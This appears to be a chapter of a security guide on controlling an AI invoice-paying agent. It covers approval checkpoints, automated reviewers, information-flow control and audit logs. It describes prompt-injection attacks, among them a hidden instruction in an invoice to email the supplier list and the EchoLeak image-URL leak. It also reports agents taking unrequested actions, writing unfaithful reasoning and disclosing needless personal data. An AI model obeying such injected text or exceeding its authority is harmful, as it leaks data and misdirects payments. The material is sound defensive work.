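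If the approver doesn't answer, the gateway should block the action. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. Otherwise an attacker could time a forged invoice for a public holiday. Some genuine suppliers will be paid late as a result, so the company needs a deputy for each approver.

### The cost of asking

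If a careful check takes three minutes, approving all 400 daily invoices would take 20 hours, or two and a half clerks working full time. Approving only the 40 above €2,000 takes two hours. Those 40 invoices come to more than €80,000 of the €240,000 the agent pays out each day, so checking a tenth of the invoices covers at least a third of the money. The agent pays the other 360 without human approval, and a forged €1,800 invoice could be among them.

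In an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people using a conventional approval prompt took a median of 16 seconds to decide and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. At 16 seconds each, an approver could get through 400 invoices in under two hours.

### Whether people read the requests

The main objection to approval checkpoints is that people stop reading the requests and click "allow". NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on login systems in which an attacker sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Automation bias makes the problem worse after a long run of good requests.

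Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

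A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. A research vendor hired by Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it makes an automated alternative.

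Independent studies have found less extreme but still high error rates. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions. Some of the approvals may reflect a real preference, since 88% of this group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

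Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were bad, as were more than a third in Yan's, while Anthropic's included only one bad request per session. People caught the smallest share of bad requests where they were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish whether rarity was the cause, but approvers in a real company will mostly see legitimate requests, so the lower catch rates may be more relevant.

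Asking for approval more often can therefore reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires. In its model, a system that asks five times can stop an attack that gets through a system that asks hundreds of times. If the invoice company required approval for everything, its approver would reach 50 requests within the first hour.

People also turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information.

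Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up supervision. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow or doing too much. These users were evidently paying attention, but the figures don't show how many dangerous actions they stopped.

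The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these estimates and could not see every safeguard. They suggest that many deployers could require approval only for irreversible actions and would then need to ask very rarely. The invoice company would have to ask more often, because its agent's main job is to send money.

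### Fewer and clearer requests

Letting users set standing rules can reduce approval requests. Yan asked one group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved everything individually. A rule reliably reduces the approver's work only if it allows or forbids an action outright, as the company's ban on changing bank details does.

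Clearer requests have better evidence behind them. In one of the scenarios used by Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send the file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only this step looks harmless. The researchers gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information:

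| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

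Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. The further improvement from the log to the arranged version could be due to chance, because the groups were so small. An approval request for a €6,000 invoice could show the matching order, the delivery record and the supplier's usual amounts, all taken from the company's own records.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing users whether an action is reversible and letting them reject a whole approach as well as a single step. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A gateway that offered "always allow this supplier" after ten approvals could make that mistake.

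The company can check on its approvers too. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change a request and how long they take. An approver who clears 40 invoices in ten minutes spends 15 seconds on each and probably isn't making the three-minute check. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the approvers are careless or that the agent is doing well. To find out, the company could plant a few forged invoices, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and count how many the approvers catch.

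An agent does not need to ask for approval before taking actions whose effects cannot leave its sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and network access breaks the isolation. A payment has to leave the sandbox to be useful, so the company could instead queue small payments until the evening, which would give staff some hours to cancel a bad one.

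### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is an AI model that judges an agent's requests in place of a person. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions.

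In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A payments reviewer with the same error rate would wrongly hold one or two of the 360 smaller invoices each day. Anthropic's reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

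The automated reviewer did far better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. The tired testers refused only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

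Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. The effect was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automated reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

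Results depend heavily on the cases tested. Claude Code's classifier did far worse on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Tallam cites. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the reviewers in three coding agents and finds that they perform better when given exact details of what the user has authorised. A list of approved orders would help the invoice agent's reviewer in the same way.

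The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) describes an attack he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as a routine part of testing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison's answer is to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker took control.

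## Data access controls: what an agent may read and where the data may go

Willison's recommendation to keep sensitive data away from an agent is of limited use when the agent needs that data for its work. The invoice agent has to read the order database to match an invoice to an order, and it has to email suppliers when a delivery is missing. The company therefore needs both access control, which determines whether the agent may read something, and information-flow control, which tracks the data after the agent has read it and restricts where it may go.

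Access control alone cannot stop the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to a competing supplier. The agent needs both price lists to check invoices and must be able to write to both suppliers, so a gateway that checks each permission separately would allow the leak. An information-flow rule can forbid it by allowing each supplier's prices to be sent only to that supplier and the company's own staff.

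An agent still needs access controls when flow rules limit where its data may go. If the agent could read the payroll, a flow rule might keep the salaries inside the company, but a clerk could still ask the agent what her manager earns. Each secret the agent reads also restricts where it may send its later work, so limiting what it reads often leaves it able to do more.

### Permissions on rows and documents

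A database with row-level permissions adds a condition to every query. If the clerk handles only office suppliers, a request for all open orders returns only the orders from office suppliers, however the agent words it. Column-level permissions do the same for fields, so the agent can see a supplier's name without its bank details. Both require the database to identify the clerk the agent is working for, which it can do from a delegated access token. If the agent instead connects through one account with full access, the database returns every matching row and field, and the data is protected only by how the model behaves.

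Contracts and letters aren't stored as database rows, so companies attach to each document a list of the people who may open it. Agents usually search an index of passages cut from these documents, and the search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. The program that builds the index can normally read every document. Unless each passage keeps its document's access list, a clerk who asks about pay may get a passage from the finance director's contract, which she isn't allowed to open.

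Permission-aware retrieval filters passages by the user's access rights before any text reaches the model. Filtering the model's answer is weaker, because the filter may miss a paraphrase of a forbidden passage. Access lists copied into an index go out of date, so the system should check the original document's permissions when it fetches a passage.

IMDA's framework describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, stayed within each user's permissions. The testers logged in to seven accounts with different rights and held conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with rights only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, which helps reveal partial leaks. They also gave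 the agent nearly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

### Memory, masking and values the model never sees

An agent may keep data after the task that needed it has ended. In *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), France's data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) distinguish an agent's context, which the system deletes when the task ends, from its memory, which persists. If a user deletes a sensitive file, one or more agents may still hold a copy in memory. CNIL and CIANum suggest giving each agent a separate memory that other agents cannot automatically read, limiting its size, and making entries expire.

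The invoice agent could store for 90 days the fact that a supplier always bills in two parts, without keeping the invoices. Its memories also need access lists. Otherwise, information it stored while working for the finance director could appear in its answer to a clerk.

Masking replaces all or part of a sensitive value before it reaches the model. The agent might receive only the last four digits of an account number, or a placeholder that the gateway replaces with the real number when it makes the payment. The model can then use the account without receiving the full number.

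Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, limits what its monthly payroll agent can read and do, according to IMDA's case study. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may access, the rules for contributions and expenses, and the maximum total transfer. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from other software. The calculations happen there, and the agent receives only employee reference codes and the category of any problem. The environment also checks each of the agent's actions against the credential, blocks any that the credential doesn't allow, and records every step.

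A hidden instruction in an expense claim cannot make this agent reveal a salary, because the agent has never received salary data. The case study describes the risk as eliminated by design. That is true of the values themselves, but a category flag such as "over the medical limit" would still give the agent information about an employee's health.

The method also suits payroll better than invoices, because ordinary software can calculate salaries from fixed formulas, while a person or a model has to read a supplier's invoice. The invoice company could still use it for bank details, with a tool that compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file and returns only a "yes" or "no" to the agent.

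### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Suppose the invoice agent can read a bill from an employment law firm, a run of cancelled orders and a notice diverting deliveries from one warehouse. Any accounts clerk is allowed to see each of these, but together they suggest that the company is about to close the warehouse and dismiss its staff. A clerk might work this out too, but the agent reads all 400 invoices a day and can answer a question about them in seconds.

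CNIL and CIANum warn that an agent can cross-reference sources to infer more and more about a person's private life. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also warns, in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents, that an agent may infer especially protected information, such as someone's health, even when the agent's purpose is unrelated to that information.

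Row and document permissions cannot prevent this, because the user may read every item. Ordinary information-flow labels miss it too, because they usually let all staff read a summary of three records if all staff may read each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore treats the right to draw inferences as separate from the right to read data.

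Enforcing that right is difficult, but a gateway can at least keep certain sources apart. Once the agent has opened a legal bill, the gateway could refuse it access to warehouse records until it starts a new task with an empty context. Consultancies use a similar rule to stop the same employee from advising two competitors. The gateway will block only the dangerous combinations that the company foresees.

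An agent that serves several people at once has to consider who will see its answer as well as who asked. In a team's chat channel, it could read whatever the person asking may read, then post the answer only if everyone in the channel may see its sources, and otherwise reply privately. The system therefore has to track each answer's sources.

Some companies give outsiders a separate agent instead. IMDA reports that Stability Solutions, a blockchain firm, built one to answer questions about the firm and gave it a selected set of data. The firm's internal agents choose that data, so the protection depends partly on how well they select it.

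### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause an agent to send the private data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

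Meta turned the idea into a design rule that October. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Because Meta's version also covers changes an agent makes, it applies to harms other than data theft, such as a hijacked payment.

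The invoice agent does all three. The company has to let it read untrusted content, since suppliers write the invoices, but it can restrict what the agent sends out. Instead of free-form email, it could give the agent a tool that sends a fixed message about a missing order to the address on file. A hijacked agent could then send a false complaint but could not leak the supplier list.

If the company applies the Rule of Two to each session separately, memory can let an agent get around it. The agent might read a malicious invoice today, save a note that includes the invoice's instruction, and follow that instruction tomorrow in a session that involves no invoices.

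The channels through which data can leave are also easy to overlook. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that even a web search can have effects that outsiders can observe. If the agent searches for a supplier's name and its confidential price, whoever runs the search service receives both.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used a channel of this sort. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and put data from those documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would load the image without a click, sending the data to the outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

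Permission-aware retrieval would not have prevented this, because the employee was allowed to read the documents Copilot retrieved. The system needed a reliable rule about where data could go once an outsider's email was in the same context.

### A poisoned invoice, label by label

Information-flow control provides such rules by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the data moves. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft use a secrecy label, which lists who may read the data, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have tampered with it.

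Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to process the new invoices. One of them, for €840, contains hidden text telling the agent to email the full supplier list to an outside address. The agent reads the invoice, obeys, and fetches the list. Its context now contains the following:

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| The invoice | Accounts staff and the paper supplier | Untrusted |
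| The supplier list | Accounts staff | Trusted |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Accounts staff | Untrusted |

The last row comes from the rules for combining labels. For secrecy, only people who may read every source may read the result:

*readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

The system treats a result as trusted only if every source is trusted. It applies this rule to everything in the model's context because it cannot determine precisely which passages influenced the model.

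When the model proposes the email, the gateway makes two checks, neither of which depends on recognising the hidden text as an attack. The trust check allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to take it. The invoice could have influenced this decision, so the call fails. The secrecy check allows data out only if every recipient may read it. Only the accounts staff may read this data, and the outside address is not theirs, so the call fails this check too.

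The company needs both checks. If the hidden text asked for a second payment of €840, only the trust check would stop it, because no secret would leave the company. The secrecy check is needed when no outsider has interfered, such as when the clerk herself asks the agent to email the list to a friend.

The system tracks the data an agent sends, but an observer can also learn from what the agent chooses to do. For example, if the agent asks a supplier for a discount only when a competitor is cheaper, the request reveals that the competitor's price is lower, even though it contains no figures. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a rule against all such leaks would block too much ordinary work.

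### Planning without reading the invoice

The trust check would also block the genuine €840 payment, because the agent's context becomes untrusted once it has read any invoice.

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses actions. When the mailbox tool returns an invoice, ordinary software stores the text in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The planning model can call a second model, which has no tools, to extract the order number and the amount into new variables. The planning model then passes those variables to the payment tool without reading the invoice. Willison had proposed this division of work between two models, known as the Dual LLM pattern.

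Hidden text can still mislead the second model, perhaps into reporting €1,840 instead of €840, but the gateway can catch that error by comparing the amount with the order. The second model cannot email the supplier list because it has no way to send email.

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the invoice before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the second model to a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether the invoice is a reminder. A choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. An attacker might change the answer but could not fit an instruction into it. A company could therefore let the planner act on such answers even though they come from untrusted text.

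CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the agent's plan in advance. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and a separate interpreter runs it. For an invoice, the program might extract the order number and amount, look up the order, and pay if the order matches the invoice. Text hidden in the invoice can change a value but cannot add a step to the program. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call.

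However, a plan made in advance is less flexible. The program may have no step for a supplier's message that half the order will follow next week. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent write further programs in response to what it finds. Before each program runs, software called a type checker examines what kinds of data and effects it uses, and rejects it if it could break the policy. The agent can also create a sub-agent for each customer with access only to that customer's data, and a sub-agent can never have looser rules than its parent. In the researchers' tests, the system completed more tasks than CaMeL.

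### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of these systems are tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Costa and colleagues used its 97 ordinary tasks and GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's leading ones. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks, and none succeeded with the checks on.

The researchers had an advantage that a company would lack. They marked as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. The checks also prevented the agents from finishing many legitimate tasks:

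| Tasks completed, with no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. The checks rarely interfered with travel tasks, so FIDES gained little there, and GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's result in travel rose from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss should shrink as models improve.

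Better models will not recover all of the banking tasks, because many of them told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust check exists to prevent. An invoice raises the same problem because it is a file containing a request for payment. The company's agent pays only invoices that match an order, so the authority to pay comes from the company's own records.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. A newer design called CoDA blocked every attempt by attackers who kept adapting their methods, in all the test environments. But the researchers supplied a perfect policy for each task, according to *Only What You've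 Signed up For* (2026). Much of the difficulty for a company would be writing those policies itself.

Filters that try to recognise malicious text can interfere with legitimate tasks just as much and offer less protection. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from below 10% to zero, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated to get past the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% of the time in banking.

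The same research suggests that vague requests make attacks easier. In banking tests with no defences in place, using Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older Google model, 66.7% of attacks succeeded when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user specified everything. "Deal with this invoice" is therefore probably riskier than "pay this invoice if it matches order 5518".

### Labels that spread too far

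Combining data can only make labels stricter. This leads to label creep, in which more of the agent's work picks up secret and untrusted labels over a long job, and the gateway blocks more of it.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitivity labels spread through networks of agents, without running any language models. Each simulated agent took on the strictest label it met and kept it. In one test, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which returned sensitive data. The share of calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central agent than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly.

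Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but it created more links to monitor. A network of *n* agents that can all contact one another has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement prevented label creep altogether, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax labels.

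Tracking influence more precisely would make some labels unnecessary. If an email to a supplier draws only on that supplier's order, it doesn't need the labels of everything else the agent has read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with NeuroTaint, a system that tries to identify which data really affected an action. In 140 harmless cases where the data had not spread, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 cases where data had indirectly influenced the agent's choices, FIDES detected 17 and NeuroTaint detected 37. But in 14 other harmless cases, which involved several sources or overlapping topics, FIDES raised nine false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 14.

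*Sightline* (2026) also removes labels from inputs that did not affect a tool call. It let none of 34 attack calls through, but with so few attacks its true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. Such systems estimate which inputs affected a call, and a wrong estimate could remove a label that should have stayed. A company that uses them accepts less certainty in return for fewer blocked tasks.

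A person can also approve an exception, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests. If the company's auditor needs the supplier list, a manager could add the auditor to its permitted readers. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a separate check before sensitive records go to an unknown recipient. The checker sees the message and all the records that may have contributed to it, which helps it detect a paraphrase or a coded reference. This could reduce how many messages a person has to review.

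### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Invoices often contain personal data, such as the name, home address and bank details of a self-employed electrician. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, the company needs a specific purpose for using that data (purpose limitation) and may use only the data that the purpose requires (data minimisation).

Both principles are hard to apply to an agent that decides for itself what to look up. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to cover whatever an open-ended agent might do. The company can check the agent's access against a purpose like "paying suppliers' invoices", but "supporting the finance department" would justify access to almost anything. The ICO also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later, and compares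 managing this access to least privilege.

Those the ICO consulted disagreed about how much data an agent should be able to access at the start. Some wanted users to grant access gradually, as the agent proved reliable. Others favoured wider access from the beginning, because agents perform better with more context.

CNIL and CIANum describe an agent with access to a user's mailbox, calendar and documents. It may consult all of them to answer one question, then store what it found or pass it to an outside service. They recommend letting users choose which data an agent can access and showing them, for each task, which data it used and which services received it. They also suggest a separate session for each purpose. Without this separation, someone who asks for their data to be corrected or deleted may not know which agent holds it.

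Neither publication sets binding rules. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO's January 2026 report says it is not guidance, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes the French note of 20 July as exploratory. But both authorities stress that existing data protection law applies to agents.

An agent may also disclose too much without being attacked. IMDA reports that Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or acted as if it had to pass on everything it had received. The case study suggests giving the agent more specific instructions. A tool that accepts only the fields the form requires would be more reliable, although an agent could still put unnecessary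 details in a free-text box.

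## Accountability chains: who answers for what an agent does

If an agent passes on personal details it should have withheld, somebody has to find out how it happened, correct it and perhaps pay compensation. These jobs can fall to different people, so it helps to separate four notions. Attribution establishes which agent took an action. Responsibility is the duty to prevent the harm. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for the harm.

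Suppose a fraudster persuades a clerk to register a fake supplier, and the invoice agent pays that supplier €1,800 for goods that never arrived. The log shows that the agent made the payment. The clerk was responsible for vetting the supplier, and the team that built the agent was responsible for making it check deliveries. The finance director is accountable to the board. The company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster, the bank or a software vendor.

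An accountability chain can hold for some of these notions (attribution, accountability, responsibility and liability) and break for others. If the agent used the clerk's login, the bank's records list the wrong party and attribution fails, but the company is still liable to any supplier it should have paid. If the agent's owner resigned and nobody took over, nobody is accountable, even if the company's logs are perfect. If a vendor's faulty update caused the error, the vendor was responsible for preventing the loss, but the company pays for most of it when the contract caps the vendor's liability at one month's fees.

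### What to record about one payment

Attribution depends on the log. Suppose the agent pays a €6,000 invoice for office furniture, which needs a person's approval. A useful record would contain at least the following:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, running copy 3 | Which agent made the call |
| Version | Model, instructions, tools and gateway rules in use that day | Whether the error began with a recent change |
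| User | The clerk who started the batch | Whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Delegated authority | One payment of €6,000 to this supplier, expiring at 14:05 | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Data read | Reference numbers of the invoice, order and delivery record | What could have influenced the agent |
| Policy decision | Held because it exceeded €2,000, then permitted | Which rule the gateway applied |
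| Approver | Purchasing manager, 14:02, with a copy of the request she saw | Who agreed, and to what |
| Result | Bank's confirmation and reference number, 14:03 | Whether the money moved |

The gateway should write this record, because a confused or hijacked agent could leave things out. The gateway should also log the calls it refuses, because a refused attempt to change bank details, for example, may be the first sign of a hijacking.

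When several agents share a job, each handoff needs its own entry. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of records linking the source data to the decision, the action and its effects, with minimum fields at every stage. If the warehouse agent wrongly reports that the furniture arrived, the handoff entry shows that the invoice agent relied on that report. Tallam describes a token design by Prakash that carries part of this record with the request. Each delegation adds a link to the token, and nobody can remove earlier links unnoticed.

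### Making later changes visible

Somebody who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. The gateway can make such edits detectable with a hash, the same kind of short string that ties an approval to one exact payment. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it:

*hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)*

Here *H* is a standard hash function. A simplified log, with invented four-character hashes, might look like this:

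| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads an invoice for €6,000 | 0000 | 4f1a |
| 2 | Purchasing manager approves €6,000 | 4f1a | c92e |
| 3 | Bank confirms €6,000 | c92e | 07bd |

If someone later changes the approver in entry 2 to the finance director, the entry's hash changes, perhaps to 58d3, and no longer matches the c92e stored in entry 3. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

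An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash as well, or delete the last few entries. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of records undetected, which is about 50 payments at the agent's usual pace.

Hashes can show whether a log entry has been changed, but not whether it was accurate when written or whether the gateway failed to log an action. If the agent pays through a browser already logged in to the bank, the payment will be missing from the log even though the hashes are still valid. Comparing the log with the bank statement each day would expose the missing payment.

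Logs can also accumulate sensitive data. If each entry contained the full invoice, the company could not delete a self-employed electrician's address without breaking the chain. It can instead keep documents elsewhere and put only a reference and a hash in the log. Each hash should include a random value stored with the document. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short item, such as an account number, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

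### Logged actions and stated reasons

Many agents also write out their reasoning, which can help an investigator but can be wrong, because a model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text. IMDA warns that this reasoning differs from human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did. It cites *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When the hints changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

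Suppose the invoice agent writes that it paid because the delivery record confirmed the furniture had arrived. If the gateway logged no call to the delivery system, that explanation is false. If the gateway did log the call, the explanation is possible but unproven, since the agent may have read the record and then paid because of hidden text in the invoice.

Investigators can test the explanation by rerunning the same version of the agent on copies of the same data, with a simulated bank. If it pays in 19 of 20 runs with the hidden text and in one of 20 without it, the text very probably caused the payment. They need repeated runs because a model can respond differently to identical input. Being able to run this test is a good reason to keep both the version and the data.

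Stated reasons can still suggest where to look, as they did for the social-assistance agent that disclosed too much.

### Named owners and divided duties

A company can identify an agent from its logs, but it still has to decide who answers for that agent. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, linking that identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department, and keeping all identities in a central register. A named person is a safer choice than a department, because people in a department may each assume that someone else is watching the agent.

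IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for agents among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security staff set minimum safeguards and try to break into the system. Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for a system that drafts sections of internal reports with three agents, which mostly work in sequence. According to IMDA's case study, the use-case owner confirms that the system has a legitimate purpose, ensures that people oversee it, and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team assesses the risks and advises on controls. The AI Factory unit builds and maintains the system, and watches for changes in the underlying model instead of leaving that to users. Subject specialists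 check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

This arrangement depends heavily on the specialists, because a bad draft does little harm until somebody uses it. The invoice agent makes about 360 payments a day that nobody reviews beforehand. If the company copied PwC's four roles, nobody would fill the last one for most payments, so the company would need to assign that duty in another form. For example, a clerk might check a random sample of the previous day's payments and report the error rate to the agent's owner.

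Agents often end up without an effective owner when people change jobs. Suppose the invoice agent's owner leaves in June. If the agent runs on permissions derived from her account, closing the account may stop all payments, while leaving it open keeps a former employee's permissions active. If the agent has its own identity, it will keep running, perhaps for months, with alerts going to a mailbox that nobody reads.

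The company can prevent this by linking the register of agents to its staff records. When the owner resigns, the system lists her agents and prompts her manager to name a successor, who must accept the role before the owner's last day. The successor reviews the agent's permissions and replaces any credentials her predecessor could have copied. The log keeps the old owner's name on past decisions, so an investigator in October can see who was in charge in May. If nobody accepts the role, the safest default is to suspend the agent.

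### Contracts and disclosure

The company's accountability chain also includes its vendors. Suppose the software firm replaces the model behind the invoice agent, and the new model starts treating credit notes as bills. The company did not replace the model and may not know that it was replaced.

IMDA recommends contracts that set out each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking vendors how their agents handle data and whether customers can see logs of tool calls and access. If the answers are poor, the company can choose another product, build its own or keep sensitive data away from the agent. For the invoice agent, the contract should also require notice of model changes and prompt access to the vendor's logs after an incident.

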